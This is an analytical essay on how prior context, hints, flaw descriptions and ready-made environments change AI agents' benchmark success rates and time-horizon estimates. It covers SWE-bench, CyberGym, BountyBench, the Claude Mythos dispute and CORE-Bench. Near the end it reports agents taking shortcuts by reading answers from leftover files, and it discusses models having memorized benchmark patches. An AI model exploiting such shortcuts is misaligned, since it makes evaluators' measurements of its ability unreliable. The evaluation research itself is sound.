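Multiplying the 143-day doubling time on METR's own tasks by 0.405 gives a predicted doubling time of about 58 days on SWE-bench Verified. The observed doubling time is 70 days, so on these numbers the annotators' assumption about familiarity would be more than enough to explain the faster trend.

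Six tasks are thin evidence for this explanation, especially since four of them vary tenfold among themselves. The weakest number is the 3.9 minutes, which is not a measurement but the geometric mean of 1 and 15, so it would change if the range started elsewhere. If a typical task in that group would take the imagined engineer ten minutes, γ is 0.56 and the predicted doubling time is 80 days. The observed 70 days lies between the two predictions, so the explanation is reasonable, but the data cannot show that it is complete.

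Familiarity with the code does not seem to explain the whole difference between the SWE-bench trend and METR's own. Every task in the easiest SWE-bench group counts as 3.9 minutes, yet the fitted horizons of the two weakest models, Claude 3 Opus and an early GPT-4, are 0.8 and 1.2 minutes. Both are below the shortest task length in the data, so they depend on the shape of the fitted curve, and they determine where the trend starts. The horizons also differ after conversion to a newcomer's time. With γ at 0.405, the same two pairs of times make k about 19, which converts o1's SWE-bench horizon of 51 minutes into 93 minutes for a newcomer. On METR's own tasks, o1's horizon was 39 minutes. All six models show such a gap, between roughly twofold and fourfold. Familiarity with the code cannot be the cause, because the conversion already allows for it. The SWE-bench tasks must have been easier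 for models in some other way, perhaps because the projects are public and well represented in training data.

### The time it takes to get started

Both comparisons fit the idea that a newcomer needs start-up time before doing any useful work. On the three five-minute issues from METR's repository, contractors needed 64 to 88 minutes more than maintainers. On the 20-minute Issue 8, the extra time was 93 minutes and the fix was still not ready. The added time varies much less than the ratio of the two groups' times. On SWE-bench Verified, it was 29 minutes for the short tasks and 12 for the long ones, but there were too few attempts to read much into that difference.

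Newcomers needed surprisingly little extra time on the SWE-bench tasks, given that annotators imagined an engineer with a few hours' preparation. The newcomers evidently learned only the part of the codebase that the fix touched. Well-known projects may also be easier to learn than a private repository with its own conventions.

METR gave a similar explanation when it announced the time horizon results, saying that leaving out familiarization time changes estimates a lot for short tasks, where it is a large share of the total, and less for longer ones. If a newcomer needs an extra 75 minutes to get started on any job, one that takes an insider five minutes takes the newcomer 16 times as long, a two-hour job takes 1.6 times as long, and an eight-hour job takes 1.16 times as long. Under this rule, unlike the γ formula, the newcomer never finishes first.

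Start-up time also affects METR's ordinary tasks, to a lesser degree, although they are supposed to need little context. Kwa and colleagues watched and annotated recordings of 50 baseline attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, baseliners spent 25 to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Baseliners also spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information, such as how to do port forwarding (a way of redirecting network connections). This is general technical knowledge, so a baseliner who had used it the week before would have been faster without knowing anything more about the task.

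Kwa and colleagues warn that this overhead makes the times for short tasks hard to interpret. It also understates the differences between short tasks. If every task includes five minutes of reading and submitting, a 10-minute task contains five minutes of work and a 20-minute task contains 15. An agent whose measured horizon doubles from 10 to 20 minutes has therefore tripled the work it can do. On a ten-hour task, the same five minutes make little difference. A survey of 50 recordings gives a range for the overhead that is too wide to correct the times of individual tasks, but it does show that people must spend time absorbing the framing of even a task designed to be self-contained.

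### Whether the gap closes on longer tasks

How much this gap affects forecasts depends on its size for tasks longer than those in either comparison. An early commentary, *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, applied the measured gap unchanged to long tasks. It estimated that tasks which took METR's baseliners 50 minutes, and which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an even chance of completing, might take someone who knew the codebase only 3 to 10 minutes. For the forecast of AI that can do a month of work, it used a tenfold context penalty, the middle of the range, and multiplied it by five to require 80% reliability instead of 50%. The resulting fiftyfold difference is 5.6 doublings, or 40 months at one doubling every seven months, and the context penalty accounts for about 23 of those months.

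One commenter on that piece objected that the gap of 5 to 18 times arises only because the insider brings months of context to a job of a few minutes. On a month-long project, the commenter argued, the newcomer has time to learn what the insider knows, so the job might take two months, or perhaps six in an especially tricky field, but not five to 18. The commenter estimated that prior context would give an advantage of two to four times, or possibly none, on a demanding task such as adding an optimization to the compiler toolkit LLVM. A factor of two is one doubling, which delays the forecast by seven months. The commenter still accepted that a lack of context would make agents with horizons of 8 to 32 hours considerably less useful.

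The commentary agreed that the gap should narrow, but left open whether it had begun to narrow on tasks of the length models could then complete. A person may not learn enough about a project in an hour to start benefiting from that knowledge. In that case, the ratio could stay high through the first hours and fall only later. The commentary also considered the possibility that insiders gain most on the shortest tasks, which amounts to a γ below 1.

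The reply's figures imply a much weaker effect than the SWE-bench Verified figures do. If the gap is sixteenfold at five minutes and two- to fourfold at one month, γ averages 0.73 to 0.82 over that range. The doubling time measured in an insider's time would then be about 18 to 27% shorter than METR's, compared with 60% shorter under the SWE-bench figures. The two sets of figures are compatible if the gap shrinks steeply over the first few hours and slowly after that.

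Hiring offers some indirect support for the view that a month is long enough to catch up. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their forecasting target partly because new employees begin to finish onboarding and produce value at around that point. An AI with a one-month horizon might acquire context as an employee does, and so handle high-context work as well as low-context work. But in the source they cite, onboarding takes anywhere from a few weeks to more than a year. For a job at the upper end of that range, a month-long task would end before the newcomer had caught up.

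There is also reason to expect start-up time to grow with task length. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* quotes HCAST's designers, who acknowledge that most work by software and machine-learning engineers refers to earlier context that is hard to describe compactly. A small fix may require knowing only one part of a codebase, while a project lasting months may depend on the organization's plans, the history of abandoned approaches and colleagues' spoken agreements. If longer tasks need more of this knowledge, a fixed start-up time of 75 minutes is far too low for them. The reply's own figures include this growth, since a one-month job that takes a newcomer two months has a start-up time of a month.

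An agent can read documents much faster than a new employee can, but the agents in METR's tests did not get the chat threads, emails and plans that staff absorb over months. If an organization supplied this material, its agents could succeed at many more high-context tasks with no change in the underlying model. The gain depends on whether the agents can use the material. The failures on Issue 11 suggest they might not, because at least some of the relevant context was already in the repository.

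*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* uses the importance of context to argue against the measure itself. It argues that METR's low-context tasks compare people and AI in conditions unlike real software development, where people benefit from knowing their codebases. It recommends tasks that involve as much context as an average software job, and baseliners who already have that context.

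Maintainers' times are the right comparison for someone asking when agents could replace experienced staff, and they show how much a horizon based on low-context times can overstate an agent's ability to do so. They work poorly as a measure of task difficulty for predicting whether an agent will succeed. On METR's own issues, the success rates predicted from maintainers' times were 56 to 83%, but the agents scored 0.09 to 0.43. These times are also hard to collect, because few people know any given codebase well, and someone who has already fixed an issue can't be timed on it afresh. METR later ran a trial with developers in repositories they knew, but it did so to measure how AI tools affected their speed.

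The disagreement matters more now that horizons are long. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 16 hours, measured in newcomers' time. If newcomers differ from insiders only in needing an extra 75 minutes to get started, the agent's horizon in insiders' time is nearly 15 hours. If insiders are still ten times as fast on tasks this long, it is 1.6 hours. These estimates are 3.2 doublings apart, or about 14 months of progress at METR's 131-day doubling time. Choosing between them would require timing contractors on tasks like the first part of Issue 9, which took a maintainer 235 minutes.

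## Telling the agent where to look or how to proceed

In their two comparisons, Kwa and colleagues changed which people METR timed but not what the agents did. Other researchers instead keep the task fixed, vary how much they tell an agent about it, and measure how often the agent succeeds. Most of these experiments are in software repair and computer security, where finding the right code is often a large part of the job and a computer can check the result.

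### Handing over the right files

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes an early comparison of this kind. The paper introduced the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified is drawn, with 2,294 issues from 12 popular Python projects. A model had to write a code change that resolved the issue and passed the project's tests. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, far more than the models of 2023 could read at once, so they could be shown only selected files.

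The researchers compared three ways of choosing which code to show the model. In the realistic version, a keyword search called BM25 fetched files whose text resembled the issue. In the "oracle" version, the model received exactly the files that the project's developers had edited to fix the issue. In the third version, the researchers also cut those files down to the edited lines and the 15 lines on either side.

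| Model | Files from keyword search | Files the developers edited | Edited lines and surroundings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | 4.80% | 5.93% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 0.52% | 1.09% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | – | 9.39% |

Claude 2 resolved about two and a half times as many issues when it was given the right files, and three times as many when it was given only the relevant lines. Even then, it failed on 94% of the issues, so finding the fault was only one of its difficulties.

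The hint helped partly because the keyword search was poor. When limited to 27,000 tokens (the small chunks in which models read text), the search found all the right files for about 40% of issues and none of them for almost half. The hint also spared the model a lot of irrelevant code. When the search could return more text, it found more of the right files, but Claude 2's success rate fell from 1.96% with 13,000 tokens to 1.22% with 50,000.

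Jimenez and colleagues did not time anyone under these conditions. Annotators later estimated how long SWE-bench Verified tasks take, but those estimates cover resolving the whole issue, including finding the code to change. An evaluator who combined them with scores from the "oracle" version would credit the model with finding that code, even though the model was given it.

These scores are now out of date. By mid-2025 the best systems resolved over 70% of SWE-bench Verified, and they searched the repository themselves instead of relying on a keyword program. Even a small model, GPT-5-nano, resolved up to 31% of a sample of 100 tasks when working as an agent, according to *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing*. We can therefore infer little from the 2023 gap about how much a current agent would gain from being given the right files. *SWE-Tester* (2026) studied a related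 task, writing a test that reproduces a reported bug, and found that the main bottleneck was editing code rather than locating it. Naming the file would help an agent with that bottleneck less than it helped the agent in the two-stage example, which was much worse at finding code than at repairing it.

### When the task already contains the location

The text of an issue can reveal where the fix belongs, even if no one adds a hint. In SWE-bench Verified, 27% of the issue texts contain path information for a file that needs changing. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found several Verified issues that described the developers' fix word for word, including the files to change. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual check of 251 patches that an early GPT-4 agent wrote for SWE-bench issues. Of those issues, 32.67% included the complete solution.

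Agents seem to succeed more often when given such details. In *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, 35 of the 61 bugs that models repaired came with a specific case that triggered the bug. None of the 25 bugs that models failed to repair had an explicit solution hint. But the two groups also differed in other ways, so the hints may explain only part of the difference in outcomes. For example, 49 of the 61 repaired bugs needed changes to a single file, while 15 of the 25 unrepaired bugs needed changes to several.

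A person timed on the same issue would read the same clues, but a model may also remember where the fault was, which a newcomer cannot do. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested for this by asking ten models to name a file that needed changing, given only the project's name and the issue's text, with no code or list of files. The average repository in the test had 764 Python files.

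OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the weakest of the ten models managed 60%. Some issues make the answer easy by mentioning a path or an import statement, but o3 still scored 70% on the rest. On issues from seven other popular Python projects, the best score was 53% in the paper's text, or 56% in its chart labels. Models also did worse on newer issues from the original 12 projects.

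Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized some individual tasks and are also biased towards the 12 projects. However, a model could guess the right file without having memorized the task. SWE-bench Verified is a selection of clearly described issues, and a clear description makes the file easier to guess. In large projects, file names often follow the names of the features inside them, so a model that knows the project well could infer the file. In a more direct test of memory, the researchers showed models the code just before each edit, without the issue, and asked them to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one edited passage exactly in 31.6% of tasks, although some of these passages may be short enough to guess.

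It makes little difference to the time horizon whether the model has memorized the particular bug or has learned the project unusually well, because either way it starts with information that METR's newcomers had to acquire while being timed. This may help explain the part of the gap between SWE-bench Verified horizons and METR's own that familiarity with the code could not. Liang and colleagues did not measure how much this information improves models' speed or success rate in fixing bugs, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

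Researchers have since grown more doubtful about the benchmark. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) cites an OpenAI analysis of why SWE-bench Verified no longer reliably measures the coding ability of leading models. It also refines the memory test by revealing each issue piece by piece and recording whether the model recalls only the file, the logic of the repair or the patch itself. Recalling the patch helps a model more than recalling only the file, because it lets the model skip the whole task rather than just the search.

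### Security flaws with and without a description

A bug that crashes a program gives users a symptom to report, but many security flaws cause no trouble until someone looks for them. Describing such a flaw to the agent can therefore remove most of the search.

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 publicly known flaws in real software, with and without each flaw's public description. The agent had a web browser, a terminal and a few other tools, and five attempts at each flaw. It succeeded at least once on 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) when it could read the description, and on one (7%) when it could not.

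Without the description, the agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of them. With the description, 40% of individual attempts succeeded. If the description only helped the agent locate the flaw, we would expect about two successes from those five cases, even if the agent had identified each flaw in just one attempt. The numbers are too small to rule out bad luck, but they suggest that the description also helped the agent exploit the flaw after finding it.

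The agent also took a similar number of actions with and without the description (the averages differed by 14%), although the task was much larger without it. Fang and colleagues suspect that this was partly because GPT-4 could handle only a limited amount of text. A person would probably have spent longer on the task without the description, but the researchers didn't time anyone. To compare costs, they used an estimate of 30 minutes of expert work per flaw and gave no separate figure for the version without a description.

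Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, built a much larger test with 1,507 past flaws from 188 open-source projects. The agent must produce an input file that crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired version. The information comes in four levels:

- Level 0 provides only the program's source code.
- Level 1, the standard task, adds a short description of the flaw.
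- Level 2 adds the record of a crash, which lists functions, files and line numbers.
- Level 3 adds the developers' patch and the repaired code.

GPT-4.1, running in the open-source scaffold OpenHands, succeeded on 3.5% of tasks at level 0 and 9.4% at level 1. Wang and colleagues report that the extra information at levels 2 and 3 greatly increased the success rate over level 1.

Even the standard level gives the agent a good deal of help. The descriptions come from the messages developers wrote when they fixed the flaws, and the researchers removed cases where the message was too vague, for example about the flaw's approximate location and cause. One of their printed examples names the faulty function. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) uses level 1 as the most realistic setting because it resembles the situation of a developer with a bug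 report, and says that levels 2 and 3 leak parts of the solution. That is a fair choice for studying how developers handle reports, but level 0 is more realistic for studying how attackers or auditors discover flaws.

The scoring, however, fits level 0 poorly. An agent that knows only the code is free to look for any flaw, but it gets credit only for an input that crashes the original program but not the patched one. If it finds a different flaw, the patched program usually crashes too, and the run counts as a failure. In the main evaluation, 759 of the agents' inputs crashed patched programs, and some of those crashes came from previously unreported flaws. So the 3.5% understates how often the agent found a real flaw, and part of the gap between levels 0 and 1 comes from telling the agent which flaw will count.

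The researchers also counted how often agents used simple commands for searching and listing files. GPT-4.1 used them about 32 times per task at level 0, 30 at level 1, 22 at level 2 and 27 at level 3. A crash record with file names and line numbers reduced these commands by only about a quarter, so telling the agent where to look did not stop it from searching. Many of the searches found nothing useful and used up steps the agent could have spent on the rest of the task.

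CyberGym cites a study in which security experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. That task is closest to level 1, but the study used different flaws, and there are no corresponding times for the other levels.

CyberGym scores have risen since the 2025 paper, where the best result was 22%, from GPT-5 on a subset of 300 tasks. In *Feyospace-v1*, a September 2026 report on training security models, GPT-5.5 Cyber reaches 85.6% on the full suite and Claude Mythos Preview reaches 83.1%. The hardest information level becomes more useful as scores on the standard one approach the maximum. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) also adopts the graded design, with three levels of information for each task.

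### From an open search to a full report

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) uses software flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers. The 40 payments, called bug bounties, ranged from $10 to $30,485. Zhang, Ji and colleagues reconstructed the 25 affected systems and tested eight agents with four amounts of information. Agents given the least information had to find any of the system's known flaws. Agents at the second level were told the general class of weakness, and those at the third were also given the title of the bounty report. Agents given the most information received the full report and had to demonstrate that particular flaw.

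| Agent | No information about the flaw | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% |
| OpenAI Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% |
| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0% | 55.0% |
| Custom agent with o3 | 0% | 37.5% |

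Each agent had up to three attempts per task. All eight did far better with the report, but some gained so much more than others that the ranking changed. Codex with o3 ranked first at finding flaws on its own but only fourth with the report. The agent with GPT-4.1 found no flaws on its own, yet beat Codex with o3 when both had the report. Each flaw counts for 2.5 percentage points, so the ranking in the first column rests on very few successes. Still, an evaluator who tested only with full reports could not tell which agent was better at searching.

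Across all eight agents, the bounties for the flaws found without any information totaled $9,700. When the agents had a small hint, the class of weakness, the total rose to $18,705. Zhang and colleagues point out that because fewer than 1,000 such classes exist, an attacker or defender could run an agent once for each class. Supplying the hint this way takes computing time but no human insight, whereas a full report requires somebody to have already found the flaw and written it up.

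The lowest and highest levels differ in what counts as success as well as in how much information the agent gets, so comparing them does not fully isolate the effect of information. The open search accepts any known flaw. With the full report, the agent must produce one specific result, and it also receives a program that checks for that result, along with any details it needs to produce it.

Agents on the same benchmark also had to repair the flaws, given a description. Codex with o3 repaired 90% but found only 12.5%. The effect of a hint depends on this kind of gap between finding and repairing, although the two tasks also have different success criteria. The paper reports that adding a system and its tasks takes up to tens of hours, mostly to build and check the environment, but it does not report how long a security expert would need at each level of information.

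### The dispute over Claude Mythos

The same distinction was central to a public argument about AI capabilities in 2026. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, it presented serious flaws that the model had found in widely used software, including the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD. The security firm AISLE responded that much smaller models could do a good part of this work.

AISLE has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells a bug-hunting system that, according to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), combines proprietary models with specially trained open ones. Such a product is worth more if the system around the model matters more than access to the most powerful model.

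For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, the firm AISLE isolated the code relevant to the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to small, cheap models that anyone can download. All eight models tested detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model recovered the core of the analysis of a 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. AISLE acknowledged that Anthropic's results were real, but argued that abilities in security are "jagged", meaning that no single model is best at every task.

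The OpenBSD results were less consistent. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that one open model reconstructed the whole publicly described analysis in a single run, while another judged the faulty code sound. In a separate replication by the company Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the finding in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 missed it every time.

Critics objected to the phrase "isolated the relevant code". In the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared the two tasks to finding a needle in a haystack and telling a needle from a piece of straw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* makes a more detailed objection, that AISLE had done most of the work before the small models started because they were told which parts of the code to examine, what kind of flaw to look for and some of what to notice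 about it.

The objection is correct about the limits of the first test, which gave the small models a task like BountyBench's higher information levels, while Anthropic's claim was about something closer to CyberGym's level 0. False alarms also matter much more in an open search. Nearly all the code in an operating system is free of serious flaws, so a model that often flags sound code would produce far more false findings than real ones, and an expert would have to sort through them.

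AISLE responded with *System Over Model*, which presents a simple scanner that searches an entire codebase without being told where to look. According to AISLE, the scanner detected the same FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, again with models as small as 3.6 billion active parameters. It also found new flaws in FreeBSD that the project's maintainers confirmed.

This answers much of the objection. The new flaws are better evidence than detecting the old one again, because nobody could have arranged the test around a flaw that nobody knew about. However, if the scanner decides what the model reads and in what order, the scaffold shares credit for the search. That is legitimate when measuring a time horizon, because the scaffold is part of the agent, but having a person select the code for each test is not.

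The reply leaves some questions open. AISLE compares costs per token, but a scanner that reads a whole codebase may use many tokens, and people have to review its reports, so cost per confirmed flaw would be a better comparison. The Mythos results were also notable partly for showing that an attacker could use the flaws, which is a bigger job than detecting them.

Companies that used Mythos on their own systems reported strong results. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* collects statements from Anthropic's partners, including Palo Alto Networks' claim that leading models did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. The claim covers the whole job, including the search for vulnerabilities, and comes close to estimating how long the work would take people. But it is a company's overall impression of several models, and a year's worth of testing may consist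 of many separate jobs, which METR would not count as a single year-long task.

### Plans and other kinds of hints

Evaluators can also tell an agent how to proceed. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on 40 tasks from security competitions. Many of the tasks were too hard for the agents of the time, so the researchers broke each one into intermediate steps, called subtasks. Subtasks give an agent a plan as well as a goal, and they allow partial credit, which shows how far an agent gets even when it doesn't finish the task. But an agent that succeeds with subtasks has solved a more structured task. *Cybench* also lists how quickly the first human team solved each task in the original competition. Those teams had no subtasks, so their times are not a suitable baseline for agents that did.

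RExBench offers graded hints for larger machine-learning research tasks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes its 12 tasks, in which agents must implement expert-written extensions to published AI papers, starting from each paper's existing code. With only 12 tasks, each additional success raises an agent's score by more than eight percentage points, so small differences between hint levels would be hard to distinguish from chance.

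*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka et al., 2025) contains the fullest comparison of hint formats. The benchmark builds on a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Over a series of records, competitors cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three. In each of the benchmark's 19 tasks, the agent starts from one record's program and tries to match the next record.

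The researchers wrote three hints for each task, all describing the same improvement. One was pseudocode (an outline of the program in simplified code), one was a plain description, and one was a short imitation of a research paper. They scored each run by the share of the speed-up it recovered. If the next record cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent got to nine, it recovered half. They tested four models with five scaffolds and six combinations of hints, three times each, for 6,840 runs in total. The ranges in the table below cover the five scaffolds.

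| Hint | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% | 5–18% |
| Plain description | 16–26% | 6–10% | 3–14% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% | 6–34% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% | 10–31% |

Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. With pseudocode, o3-mini recovered roughly twice as much as with the other two hint formats, although all three described the same change. Adding the plain description to the pseudocode made its results worse. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with any single hint than with none, but much better with all three together. The researchers suggest that R1 tried to implement the complex changes in the hint and produced faulty programs, whereas without a hint it often left the code unchanged.

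More information could also hurt, even when the agent seemed to lack it. One record depends on a software component possibly released after the models' training data ended. When the researchers added documentation for it, o3-mini's recovered share on that task fell from 10% to 6%, and R1's from 9% to 7%. The format of instructions may also favor people or agents even when both receive the same ones, since o3-mini did best with pseudocode, while a person might find the short paper easiest to follow.

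The starting code also affected performance. In another experiment, o3-mini had all three hints but had to build on its own earlier program instead of the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up and about 20% of the second, compared with about 60% of the second when it started from the human record. By the third step, it recovered nothing. Giving the agent a fresh human program for each task therefore hides the effects of its earlier mistakes, just as giving it a diagnosis hides the effects of a failed search.

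Zhao and colleagues did not time people on any version of these tasks. Their scores are based on how long the model takes to train, and they report a share of a speed-up rather than a success or failure. To use such a task in measuring a time horizon, an evaluator would have to set a passing score, as METR does for RE-Bench, and time people trying to reach it with the same hints.

AI systems have since set new records in the competition. *Aster* (2026) describes a system that reduced the training time from 96.8 seconds to 95.2, and cites two earlier AI systems that had also improved the record. The gains were small, at 0.9 to 1.6%, but the systems made them without a description of the next record, which did not exist yet.

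### Why higher success need not mean a longer horizon

A hint that raises an agent's success rate may also shorten the task for people. The time horizon depends on both changes, but the SWE-bench, CyberGym, BountyBench and Fang comparisons measured only the effect on agents.

Their results can still show how much human time a hint would have to save for the horizon to stay the same. Under the constant-hazard model, an agent's success rate p corresponds to log₂(1/p) half-lives, and its horizon is the human time divided by that number. For GPT-4.1 on CyberGym, the success rate of 3.5% at level 0 corresponds to 4.8 half-lives, and 9.4% at level 1 corresponds to 3.4. That is a 29% drop, so the horizon stays the same if the description also reduces human time by 29%. If it reduces human time by more, the horizon falls even though the success rate nearly triples.

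| Comparison | Success without and with the hint | Saving at which the horizon is unchanged (constant hazard) | Same, with METR's curve and a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 2: right files instead of keyword search | 1.96% and 4.80% | 23% | 60% |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1: description added | 3.5% and 9.4% | 29% | 65% |
| BountyBench, custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet: full report added | 5.0% and 67.5% | 87% | 97% |

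These percentages are rough because they treat all the tasks in a benchmark as equally long and because the BountyBench rates count the best of three attempts. The large differences between the last two columns arise where success rates are only a few percent, because the shape of the curve matters most far from the 50% point.

With the same agent runs, whether the description lengthens or shortens the horizon can depend on how long experts would need without it, which is unknown. Suppose experts need five hours for a CyberGym task at level 1, in line with the study that Wang and colleagues cite. The constant-hazard model then gives GPT-4.1 a horizon of about 88 minutes at that level. If the same experts would need six hours with only the source code (level 0), the horizon at level 0 is 74 minutes, so the description lengthens it. If they would need 50 hours, the horizon at level 0 is more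 than ten hours, so the description cuts it by 86%.

Fifty hours is a plausible guess for finding a particular flaw in a program with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. The large gain from a full report in BountyBench could likewise lengthen the horizon, shorten it or leave it about the same, because a report that took someone weeks of searching to write might let another expert demonstrate the flaw in an afternoon.

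## Preparing the environment and completing the instructions

Benchmark builders also provide help that is easier to overlook than a file name or a description of a flaw, because it is in place before anyone starts. They have usually installed the software, downloaded the data and checked that the tests run. They may also have rewritten the instructions to make clear exactly what the tests require. In the crashing program example, the newcomer's hour begins with getting the program to run. If the builders provide a computer on which it already runs, neither the human time nor the agent's task includes that work.

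### The same papers with and without a working environment

Software often fails on a new computer because it depends on other packages, sometimes in exact versions that nobody wrote down. Benchmark builders avoid this problem by supplying a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. A Dockerfile contains the instructions for building the container.

Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *CORE-Bench*, tested how much this preparation helps. An agent has to reproduce results from a published paper, using the paper's own code and data, and answer questions about them, such as how accurate a trained model was. The researchers chose 90 papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, half for developing agents and half for testing them. Every paper appears at three levels, with identical questions:

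- At the Easy level, the agent receives the output of a successful run and only has to find the answers in it.
- At the Medium level, it receives a Dockerfile and instructions for using it.
- At the Hard level, it receives the project's README file but no Dockerfile, so it must install the software and work out which command to run.

They tested AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, and CORE-Agent, a version they had adapted to these tasks.

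| Agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent with GPT-4o | 60.0% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| CORE-Agent with GPT-4o-mini | 44.4% | 32.6% | 16.3% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4o | 35.6% | 37.8% | 6.7% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4o-mini | 8.9% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The best agent's success rate fell by about two percentage points when it had to run the container itself, and by another 36 when it had no container. Some of the larger drop may come from having to find the right command, but installation was clearly a large obstacle. Agents got stuck on conflicts between package versions and repeatedly tried to install the same library. More time would not have helped much, since GPT-4o's success rate at the Hard level rose only from 26% to 31% when the researchers raised the spending limit from $4 to $10 per task on the development papers.

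Siegel and colleagues did not time people at the three levels, although they note that checking whether a paper can be reproduced may take a few hours. The break-even calculation from the hint experiments applies here too. For CORE-Agent with GPT-4o, the container leaves the time horizon unchanged if it cuts a person's time by 64% under the constant-hazard model, or by 80% under METR's curve with a slope of 1. If a person needed three hours working from the README and half an hour with the container, the cut would be 83%, more than either threshold, so giving the container to both the person and the agent would lower the horizon even though the agent's success rate nearly triples.

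Even the Hard level leaves out papers that can't be reproduced, which are part of the real job. The benchmark's papers come from CodeOcean, a website that hosts research code in runnable form. The researchers kept only those whose results they could reproduce themselves, with code that runs in under 45 minutes from a fairly simple command. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) criticizes this as a clear selection bias. Outside the benchmark, a person who has spent two hours on a broken installation doesn't know whether the code can be made to work. In a 2022 challenge that Siegel and colleagues analyzed, participants fully reproduced only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data.

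### When installation is the task

Other researchers have made setup the whole task. *EnvBench* (2025) covers 329 Python projects and 665 projects in Java and related languages. The best method configured 6.69% of the Python projects and 29.47% of the others. The success criteria are generous in one respect, since the Python check analyzes the code without running it and the Java check only requires that the code compile. Both rates are far below the best 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified, where the environment is ready. The two benchmarks tested different models, but a score obtained in a prepared environment is little evidence of whether an agent could have prepared it.

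SetupBench, which Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam released the same year, also tests whether agents can set up a development environment. *DeployBench* (2026) tests whether they can set up the software that accompanies research papers, and *EnvPilot* (2026) and *HerAgent* (2026) describe systems designed specifically for setup. Scores need careful labeling because *EnvAgent* (2026) introduces another benchmark called EnvBench, which has 54 repositories and checks each environment by running commands inside it.

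Difficult installations also affect which tasks exist. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) describes SetupAgent, a tool that builds the environments researchers need to turn repositories into benchmark tasks. It produced working environments for 44 of the 154 repositories considered for one benchmark. Projects that the tool can't install contribute no tasks, so a benchmark built this way is skewed towards software that is easy to install, even if its builders didn't intend that.

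A container with a working environment saves work for a freelancer, who would otherwise have to get an unfamiliar project running, but not for a maintainer, who already has a working environment when starting a new issue. METR's advice to picture a newcomer or contractor therefore needs a qualification when the environment is ready, because the person in that comparison knows as little about the code as a contractor but starts with a working environment, as a maintainer would.

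Evaluators still have a good reason to prepare environments. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that in the original SWE-bench, a faulty setup could make tests fail regardless of the solution. To measure whether agents can repair code, evaluators need failures to result from the repairs rather than the setup.

### How CORE-Bench's hardest level was solved

Agents have since overcome most of the setup problems in CORE-Bench. In December 2025, Kapoor announced in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 95% at the Hard level. The automatic score was 78%, and corrections to the grading raised it to 95%. The team checked the agent's answers on eight tasks by hand and accepted them. Some differed slightly from the expected value because of rounding, and others followed a valid reading of an unclear question. The team also removed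 one task because the link to its dataset no longer worked.

These faults hardly mattered when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to run into them. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then went through the agents' records and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In a typical shortcut, the agent could read the answer from a file left over from an earlier run. Some Hard tasks therefore contained information that was meant to be available only at the Easy level. The best agent still scored 100% on a corrected set of 39 tasks, so the shortcuts do not explain the progress.

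Once an agent nearly always succeeds from the README alone, a container can't raise its success rate much, but it still shortens the task for people. Giving containers to both the agent and the people would then shorten the agent's time horizon, because its successes would be on tasks that take people less time.

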